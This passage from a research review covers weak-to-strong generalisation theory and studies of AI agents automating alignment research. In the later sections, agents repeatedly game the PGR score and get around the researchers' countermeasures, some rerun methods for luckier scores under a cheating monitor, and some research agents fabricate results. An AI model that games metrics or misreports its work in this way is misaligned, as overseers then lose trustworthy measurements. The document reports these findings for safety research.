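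The condition behind this is called expansion. Lang and colleagues describe it informally as "bad" points, whose pseudolabel is wrong or missing, having many "good" neighbours with correct pseudolabels. Their bound on the student's error depends on how strongly the data have this property and on which functions the student can learn. The student must be unable to fit the wrong pseudolabels without making other errors. In the example, a student that could memorise the one misleading review would fit its label without making errors elsewhere.

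A student can also override correct labels when most of their neighbours are mislabelled. If the rule had labelled seven of the ten reviews positive and two negative, the student would call all ten positive, including the two that the rule had correctly labelled negative. Systematic errors tend to cluster like this. If a supervisor falls for invented quotations, the neighbours of a mislabelled answer may also contain invented quotations and be mislabelled too. A student that groups answers by what they claim would put the same answer next to correctly labelled ones. Whether a supervisor's errors cluster therefore depends partly on what the student treats as similar, which is one way a better representation could help.

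Earlier theory mostly studied how to combine several weak rules into one label, or treated weak labels as noisy versions of the true ones. It explained neither effect. Lang and colleagues show that a finite sample is enough to check for expansion, and report evidence that real data have it. The definition depends on which labels are wrong, so a full check also needs reference labels for at least part of the sample.

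### Pretraining as a precondition

Both theories take the student's representation as given. Yao and colleagues study how it arises, using a model in which the right answer depends on a single direction in a d-dimensional space. The student has to find this direction, and the alignment between its guess and the true direction ranges from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same direction). The task is hard because the answers have no overall linear or quadratic trend along the direction, so a student with a poor guess gets almost no information about how to improve it.

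A random guess in 10,000 dimensions typically has an alignment of about 0.01 with the right direction. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that training from such a start makes no progress if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, even when the labels are correct. The larger model would therefore do worse than a weak supervisor that already has roughly the right direction.

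In the theory, pretraining consists of finding the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most, which the researchers assume is close to the true one. This puts the student in a region where training pulls it towards the truth. If D is the student's distance from the truth, the strength of the pull is at least

μD − φ,

where μ describes how steeply the error falls towards the truth, and φ is the most that the supervisor's bias can distort the direction of training. The pull is positive as long as D is greater than φ/μ, and closer than that the bias can take over.

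Yao and colleagues prove that the student stays in the region, and they bound its distance from the truth, but they do not directly prove that it beats its supervisor. If the supervisor's direction is outside the region, the student ends up closer to the truth. If it is inside, the supervisor's distance from the truth is at most φ/μ, but the bound on the student's distance is about 1.4 times φ/μ, so the bound can't show that the student improves on its supervisor.

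In simulations, a student that started with an alignment of 0.1 never beat its supervisor. Students that started at 0.7 or higher soon beat it and then levelled off. With much longer training they slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's error, as one would expect when training on the labels rewards copying the supervisor. The proof covers only starting points within a limit of 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the truth, depending on the task, but in the simulations the result held for starting points up to about 50 degrees away.

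Among the hundreds of saved copies of Pythia and OLMo, only students with enough pretraining beat their supervisors. The theory predicts this, but so would almost any account in which pretraining is useful. A more specific result is that a linear probe's accuracy on a copy predicted that copy's later success better than its pretraining loss did. This suggests that the student needs a readable representation of the particular concept, and that general progress in predicting text is a poorer guide. However, the students were linear classifiers, which favors this result. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that theorists have proved gains without pretraining in some simple models, so their claim that pretraining is essential is best read as applying to language models and tasks that are hard to learn from scratch.

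### Eliciting a feature the student partly knows

Theories that assume a frozen network can't describe how training on weak labels changes the network. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes this change for a two-layer reward model. The true reward is a sum of parts, one for each task, and each part depends on one direction in a d-dimensional space. Pretraining gives the strong model a smaller, s-dimensional space that contains the direction for each task, but not the direction itself.

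The weak model has already learned one of the tasks well. The strong model generates inputs that lie almost entirely in the space for this task, the weak model scores them, and the strong model trains on a transformed version of the scores. The paper proves that a constant fraction of the strong model's neurons for the task learn the right direction after about s^1.5 examples, up to logarithmic factors, however large d is. The neurons for other tasks largely keep their directions if those tasks have enough neurons relative to their weight in the reward.

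The comparison is standard fine-tuning, with direct labels for the task and inputs from the whole space. Here the neurons for related tasks turn towards the target direction before the target's own neurons align with it, so the model forgets the related tasks. In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, training on the weak model's scores brought suitable neurons to an alignment of 0.95 within 10,000 steps, while those for a related task stayed near 1.0. With standard fine-tuning, the target's neurons had not converged after 20 million steps, and neurons for the related task had reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the wrong direction.

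In this paper, the student surpasses its supervisor by learning the task the supervisor teaches while keeping other abilities that the supervisor never had. The theorem does not show that the student beats its supervisor on that task, because the weak model's errors limit the guaranteed accuracy. The comparison does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones either, because the two procedures also use different inputs and different transformations of the labels.

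The proof also covers only the first layer, which holds the features, and not the second, which turns them into a reward. The paper notes that fitting the second layer to the weak scores in the usual way would drive its weights on the other tasks' neurons to zero, so the model could keep a feature but stop using it. Still, the first half of the result fits what Burns and colleagues found in real networks, where training on weak labels made the correct answers easier to read from the student's internal activity.

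### Too few labels to copy the supervisor

The student in these theories has some advantage, such as better features or a better starting point. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, removed every such advantage and still found that the student can outperform its supervisor. In their first model, both are linear regressions with the same p features, trained by the same rule without early stopping. The supervisor learns from n noisy examples, where n < p, and the student then learns from m new inputs labelled by the supervisor.

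If m is at least p, the student has enough equations to solve for all of the supervisor's weights, so it copies the supervisor exactly. If m is smaller, many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly, and the training rule picks the smallest. The student then keeps only part of what the supervisor learned. On average, it keeps a larger share of the supervisor's weight on features that vary a lot than on features that hardly vary.

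A student can become more accurate than its supervisor by losing part of the weights it is taught. Suppose the supervisor gives a weight of 1.1 to a feature that varies a lot, where the true weight is 1.0, and a weight of 0.6 to a feature that hardly varies, where the true weight is 0.1. If the student keeps 90% of the first weight and 30% of the second, it ends up with 0.99 and 0.18, both closer to the truth. But if the true second weight were 0.6, the supervisor would be right and the student's 0.18 would be wrong. When all features vary equally, the student loses the same share of signal and error, and there is no gain.

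Zeinalpour and Najafi calculated when the useful effect is larger, assuming the i-th feature has variance i^−α. They checked the formulas with 1,000 simulated trials per setting, using 400 features and a supervisor trained on 200 examples. With α = 1.8 and moderate noise, the student beat its supervisor once it had more than about 17 labels, and its advantage shrank to zero as the number of labels approached 400. With α = 2.2 and more noise, the student beat its supervisor with one or two labels, did worse with 3 to 29, and beat it again with 30 or more.

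In the second model, the student can outperform its supervisor only if it has more features, whereas in the first model it needs no advantage. The gain depends on whichever is scarcer, labels or student features. For one simulated case with 400 input dimensions, 16 supervisor features and 320 student features, the formulas predict a gain for roughly 45 to 143 labels and again above about 650. Between these ranges the student does worse than its supervisor, especially near 320 labels, where it has as many labels as features.

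The paper has no experiments with language models. It cites a large study of distillation by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), where adding more supervisor-labelled examples eventually made students overfit to the supervisor, even when the student was much more capable. This matches the paper's prediction for large numbers of labels, but doesn't confirm the mechanism. If the pattern holds generally, collecting more labels from the same weak supervisor can make the student worse, even when the new labels are as accurate as the first ones.

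### Choosing supervisors by the errors a student inherits

A developer with several weak supervisors would naturally prefer the most accurate one. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show why this can be a mistake. They assume squared error and a linear learner that treats the labels of all supervisors in the same way, for example a final layer on a frozen network. Each supervisor's error then splits into a part the student can represent, which it inherits, and a part it can't, which it filters out. When the learner finds the best fit,

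student's error = error with correct labels + inherited error,

gain over the supervisor = filtered error − error with correct labels.

The misfit result for linear students is the special case in which the error with correct labels is zero. In the following invented example, that error is 0.02.

| Supervisor | Own error | Inherited part | Filtered part | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
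| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Supervisor A is the most accurate, but B produces the best student. C produces the largest gain but the worst student, because its own error was so large. Charikar and colleagues had asked how to obtain weak models with a large misfit. The example shows that a large misfit is not a good goal in itself, and Li and Cai prove that choosing supervisors by gain can be arbitrarily worse than choosing them by the student's error.

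More unlabelled data would not solve the problem. Li and Cai construct two imaginary worlds with the same inputs, the same two supervisors and the same students, but different correct labels. The first supervisor's student has an error one unit higher than its supervisor's in one world and three units lower in the other. A developer without correct labels could not tell the two worlds apart, so any rule they used to decide whether to train the student must fail in one of them.

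The number of correct labels needed may be modest. With m supervisors, the extra error from weighting them badly is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n, where n is the number of correct labels, and it doesn't grow with the size of the student's representation. Going from 100 correct labels to 400 would cut this bound to a quarter. Li and Cai find that using weak supervisors improves on training the student with the correct labels alone when those labels are few compared with the complexity of the task, and when the best mixture of supervisors already captures most of the answer.

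Li and Cai's experiments all use synthetic data. In one, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions, and 0.34 when they had more structure. Li and Cai leave open how often real supervisors' errors have this kind of structure. Fine-tuning a whole network also breaks the assumption of a linear learner, because the effect of one supervisor's labels can then depend on the other supervisors' labels. Still, the idea fits the evidence that a student's gain depends on how similar its mistakes are to its supervisor's, and that errors shared between a judge and a model are the hardest to catch.

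### Predictions that large models could test

The misfit bound is the easiest to test, because researchers can compare two students that start from the same model and learn from the same weak labels. They would train only the final layer of the first student, which satisfies the convexity assumption, and all the weights of the second. If the model's features are good enough, the first student's gain should be close to its misfit, measured in the same units. The second student's misfit should shrink as training continues, and its gain should shrink too. The comparison should include tasks on which the larger model is worse than its supervisor, because misfit alone does not distinguish them from tasks on which it is better.

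A different experiment could separate the effects of limited data and limited training time. Burns and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall within a single pass through the data, where the number of examples and the number of training steps grew together. Researchers could instead train students to convergence on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 labels from the same supervisor. If scarce labels prevent students from copying their supervisor, accuracy should peak at an intermediate number of labels. If training time matters more, students trained on the largest set should do just as well when their training is stopped early.

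Expansion predicts which of the supervisor's mistakes the student will correct, and average accuracy would hide this. For each question that the supervisor got wrong, researchers could write a dozen paraphrases and have the supervisor label those too. If the theory holds, the student will correct a mistake when the supervisor labeled most of its paraphrases correctly, and copy it otherwise. To test feature elicitation, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same inputs, one with weak labels and the other with correct labels, and compare how much of their other abilities they lose. This would remove the difference in inputs that complicates the simulated comparison.

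Li and Cai's prediction is the most relevant to human supervision. Researchers could test it by training the same student separately on labels from two equally accurate supervisors, such as a small model with erratic mistakes and a group of people who tend to prefer long answers. A large model represents length and style very well, so it should learn more of the people's errors than the small model's, and be less accurate when trained on the people's labels. Burns and colleagues ran a similar test when they flipped the labels of the longest questions, but they did not use labels from people.

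## Automated research on weak supervision and an attempt at production use

People devised and tuned the training methods described so far. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work instead. The researchers chose weak-to-strong generalisation partly because success can be measured with a single number, the performance gap recovered (PGR). The agents raised PGR almost to its maximum on one dataset, but a method they discovered gave no measurable gain on a production model.

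### Nine agents and one score

The agents were nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each could train models in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and shared findings and code with the others. Their task was to get the highest possible PGR with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. A fine-tuning run with these models takes less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas.

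The researchers built three sets of questions with two possible answers: which of two chat responses is better, whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and whether a program is correct. They removed the reference labels for all training and test questions from the sandboxes. An agent could send its predictions for the test questions to a remote server as often as it liked, and the server returned the PGR. Some test questions came from the same sources as the training data and some from elsewhere, such as RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 for the chat responses.

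For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on the chat data. They trained the student on all the weak labels, trained it only on the confident ones, used unsupervised elicitation, and trained the student to write critiques for its supervisor. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

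Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, explains that each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did worse, reaching a PGR just under three times the human score. A fixed workflow also hurt their performance, whereas agents that planned their own work ran small experiments first and started full training only if an idea looked promising.

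### Why the comparison with people is uneven

The two people tuned methods from earlier papers, whereas the agents could invent, combine and abandon methods, and could build on the people's code. The agents also worked longer. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total.

The unlimited scoring matters more. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it essentially turned the test set into a validation set, so the agents could tune their methods to those questions. The PGR of 0.97 is therefore probably higher than the same method would get on new questions.

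Some methods may also have had an advantage over the strong ceiling. One method, which had a PGR of 0.93, combined the predictions of 16 trained students, which usually makes answers more accurate. If the ceiling came from a single model, part of that PGR comes from combining predictions rather than from better use of weak labels.

These reasons make the size of the agents' lead hard to interpret. They probably don't explain the whole lead, because the best method also did well on tasks that the agents had not used to develop it.

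### Estimating which labels are right

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail.

| Method | What it does with the weak labels | PGR on chat data |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe and random search | Trusts labels that match a pattern in the student's internal activity, then makes small random changes to the student and moves towards those that make its answers confident and independent of order | 0.93 |
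| Posterior labels | Replaces each label with an estimate of the probability that it is right | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's own representation | 0.75 |
| Two-stage curriculum | Trains on the confident labels first, then on all of them in smaller steps | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens the labels of examples from which the student learns little | 0.62 |

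The ideas are mostly familiar. Overlap density, for instance, favors examples whose neighbours have the same label, much as the theory of expansion would suggest.

The posterior method treats the supervisor as an unreliable witness. The student has an opinion of its own, called the prior, and the method works out how far the witness should change it. The result is the posterior, the probability that an answer is better once the supervisor's label has been taken into account. The method has four steps:

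1. The student, before any fine-tuning, chooses between responses A and B under several wordings of the prompt and in both orders. The log probability of A minus that of B is the margin. The average margin gives the prior, p, that A is better.
2. A small statistical model estimates how the supervisor errs on examples of this kind. Let t be the probability that the supervisor chooses A when A is better, and f the probability that it chooses A when B is better. Both depend on the supervisor's confidence, the student's average margin, how much the margin varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
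3. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the supervisor's label. If the supervisor chose A, the posterior is

P(A is better | supervisor chose A) = t × p / (t × p + f × (1 − p)).

4. The student trains on these probabilities. Its new predictions then replace the prior, and the method estimates the errors and the labels again. It does this twice.

Suppose the supervisor prefers response A, while the student's average margin is −1.1, which corresponds to a prior of 25% for A. On examples like this one, the supervisor chooses A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is better. The posterior is

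0.7 × 0.25 / (0.7 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.175 / 0.475 ≈ 37%.

The supervisor's label was A, but the new label gives B a probability of 63%. With a more reliable supervisor (t = 0.9 and f = 0.1), the new label gives A a probability of 75%, which agrees with the supervisor instead of the student. If t and f are equal, the supervisor's label carries no information and the posterior probability of A stays at 25%.

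Before training, the method sharpens confident labels and softens doubtful ones, so the 37% might become 43%. If the student gives A a probability of only 20% after training on all the new labels, and the error rates stay the same, the next round's label falls to about 30%. The confidence loss used by Burns and colleagues also mixes the supervisor's label with the student's prediction, but it gives the prediction the same weight on every example, whereas the posterior method gives the supervisor more weight where it seems reliable.

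The method estimates t and f without reference labels. Its statistical model predicts that the supervisor will choose A with probability t × p + f × (1 − p), which is 47.5% in the example, and the method picks the error rates that make the actual weak labels most likely. It therefore evaluates the supervisor against the student's own predictions. If the student and supervisor are both biased toward long answers, the student's prior might be 75% for a long but worse response that the supervisor also chose. With the first pair of error rates, the posterior is then 84%, so the method has increased confidence in a mistake that the student and supervisor share.

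The estimated rates are also not quite what Bayes' rule requires, because whether the two models agree depends on the supervisor's label, which the rates are supposed to predict. The method still worked well on the chat data.

### From chat data to Claude Sonnet 4

To find out whether the agents' ideas depended on the chat data, Wen and colleagues applied two of the best methods to maths and code. They permitted changes to the settings but not to the methods. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths. On code it reached 0.47, about double the best human-tuned result. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relies heavily on the answers the student gives without training, which are much poorer for code than for maths.

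Good results on maths show that an idea can carry over to a new task with the same two models, but using it in production changes the models too. Wen and colleagues tried the posterior method with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production training infrastructure, with a dataset of preferences about helpful chat responses. Their best configuration improved the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

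The method tested in this trial was the posterior method, which had a PGR of 0.78, according to the technical account. The trial is therefore no evidence about the method that reached 0.97, although Anthropic describes the tested method as the agents' most effective one and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method failed in production.

Wen and colleagues attribute the result to a weak signal from the student. On the production data, the base model's margins were too small to correct many labels. A margin close to zero gives a prior of about 50%. With t = 0.7 and f = 0.4, as in the worked example, the posterior for A is then 0.35 / 0.55, or 64%. Whenever the prior is 50% and the supervisor is better than chance, the posterior agrees with the supervisor, so the student trains on softer versions of the original labels, including the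 mistaken ones.

The researchers suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they asked it only for a letter, A or B. They could have let it reason before choosing, or compared the probabilities it gives to whole responses. Their explanation is plausible, since written reasoning improved AI labels in earlier work, but it is untested. One unsuccessful method on one dataset is weak evidence that automated research can't produce useful methods. The failure does fit the results of Burns and colleagues, who got their smallest gains on the preference data behind ChatGPT.

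### PGR as a target

The agents repeatedly gamed the score. Some methods got correct answers from accidental patterns in the data, and others exploited the scoring process. None of the researchers had predicted how the agents would do this. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries and changed the environment, but the agents found ways around the changes. Limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

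PGR can reward shortcuts because it measures whether the student's answers are right, not how the student arrived at them. Suppose the supervisor is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 80%, and some accidental feature of the questions also predicts the right answer 80% of the time. A student that uses only this feature has a PGR of 1, even though it has learned nothing from its supervisor and used no knowledge of the task. Agents searching for the highest score are likely to find such a feature, while people who develop a method because they think it will work on other problems seldom look for one.

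On maths and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on test questions from a different source, although such questions would normally expose a shortcut. For this reason, the agents developed their methods only on the chat data, which proved harder to game, and Wen and colleagues recommend testing each method on entirely new datasets.

For now, people can also follow the agents' methods. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to get harder if agents keep optimising for the score alone, and suggest training agents to make their work easier to follow.

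Computing the PGR requires reference labels, so agents can use it only on substitute problems, and people still have to judge whether a method will also work on the real problem.

### Stricter scoring in a later study

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) made gaming harder in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to make small open models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each agent had to submit a trained model instead of predictions, and it never saw the test examples. Before any method ran, another copy of Opus 4.8 read its code and rejected the method if it used test data or imitated a stronger model.

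For each kind of behaviour, the agents worked on several benchmarks at once. Each benchmark measured how much of the gap to a perfect result they had closed, and their score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. If it closes nothing on one benchmark, the score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by exploiting a single benchmark.

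The best methods closed from 26% of the distance (for flattery) to 96% (for reward hacking). They also reduced these behaviours on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on larger models. A monitor that read the records of all 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39. In most of the 39, the agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the reported methods came from cheating. But Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

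The check on general ability was weak. Each method had to preserve the model's ability to follow precise instructions, measured on 200 prompts, but only a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points would have disqualified it. The score fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single drop was statistically clear, but drops in all ten runs are unlikely to be due to chance. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, another version of the report, omits "reliably" and states that the methods "largely" preserve ability.

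The study also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method but could not test and revise it. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the distance on average, compared with 20% for the human proposals. These figures compare the best of about 150 agent attempts with an average person's single attempt. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal for deception at 20%. Chen and colleagues also do not treat the comparison as direct, but see it as support for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

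A final experiment came closer to production use. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, before it had received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That version was trained on only about 2,400 examples, but Sonnet 5 had optimised for this audit, whereas Anthropic's usual training has many other aims.

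It also doesn't test weak supervision in the sense of the PGR experiments, because Sonnet 5 proposed the training data but the audit determined which proposals were good. If Sonnet 5 had misjudged a proposal, the audit score would have corrected the mistake.

### Research that nobody can score

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from ideas and experiments to evaluation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that much of this evaluation cannot be reduced to a score. One of the four, Geoffrey Irving, proposed debate in 2018.

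*Automated alignment is harder than you think* distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where it is hard to specify what counts as a good result. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise because people recognise a good result when they see one. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge. One example may be deciding what an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model implies for a real one.

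Combining evidence may be another. Suppose ten studies each find no sign that a new model is secretly pursuing its own aims, and each finding is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is not. If the odds start even, ten independent findings raise them to 1,024 to 1 in favor of safety, so the risk is about 0.1%. But even if each study is sound, that conclusion could be badly overconfident if all ten rely on the same untested assumption about how such models behave. Together they may then be worth little more than one finding, which leaves a risk of 33%.

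People make this mistake too, but the paper gives several reasons why agents could make it worse. Copies of one model share their training, so their mistakes are correlated. Training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also produce far more research than people can read carefully. In physics, later experiments eventually expose a wrong result, but people may not discover a mistake about whether a model is safe until the model is in use.

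Anthropic does not claim that its agents can do this kind of work. In its summary of the April study, it says that most alignment problems are less neat than raising a PGR. The disagreement is about whether progress on scored problems will help with problems that can't be scored. Anthropic hopes that a weak-to-strong method that works across many domains could train agents to judge fuzzier tasks, such as planning a research project. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* objects that nobody can confirm such a transfer without already being able to judge the fuzzy task. The production trial somewhat supports this caution, because the posterior method did not carry over even to another preference dataset where the researchers could measure the result.

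Debate and similar methods could help people judge the agents' work directly. But the paper argues that these methods assume the answers to small questions combine simply into an answer to the large one, which is not true when the evidence is correlated.

A related dispute is about research taste, the ability to tell in advance which ideas are worth trying. Anthropic suggests that agents may be able to compensate for a lack of taste by trying many ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals from AI models with published work in blind reviews, and reviewers rated the AI proposals 20 points lower on expected success but only 4 points lower on presentation. The blinding was imperfect, since reviewers flagged 86% of the AI proposals as written by AI, compared with 39% of the human papers. The result is still compatible with Anthropic's suggestion, because a low success rate matters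 little if each attempt costs a few dollars and a server scores it. It would matter much more if a person had to spend a week judging each result.

Other experiments show a similar difference between scored and open-ended work. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 improved results on 20 scientific benchmarks by 10.4% on average, mostly through engineering such as larger models, longer training and better settings. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had three agents write papers in 13 areas of computer science, and found weak experiments and fabricated results. The August study had found that starting from a researcher's idea did not improve its agents' scores, but *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people were still pivotal in designing a benchmark, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also found that current research agents are not good enough at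 locating score gaming in a piece of work, so using agents to check other agents is not yet a dependable safeguard.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes two ways to study fuzzy research tasks with known answers. Agents could work on research problems whose results appeared after the agents' training data ends, or researchers could run sandwiching experiments, in which non-experts check the agents' research with various kinds of help.
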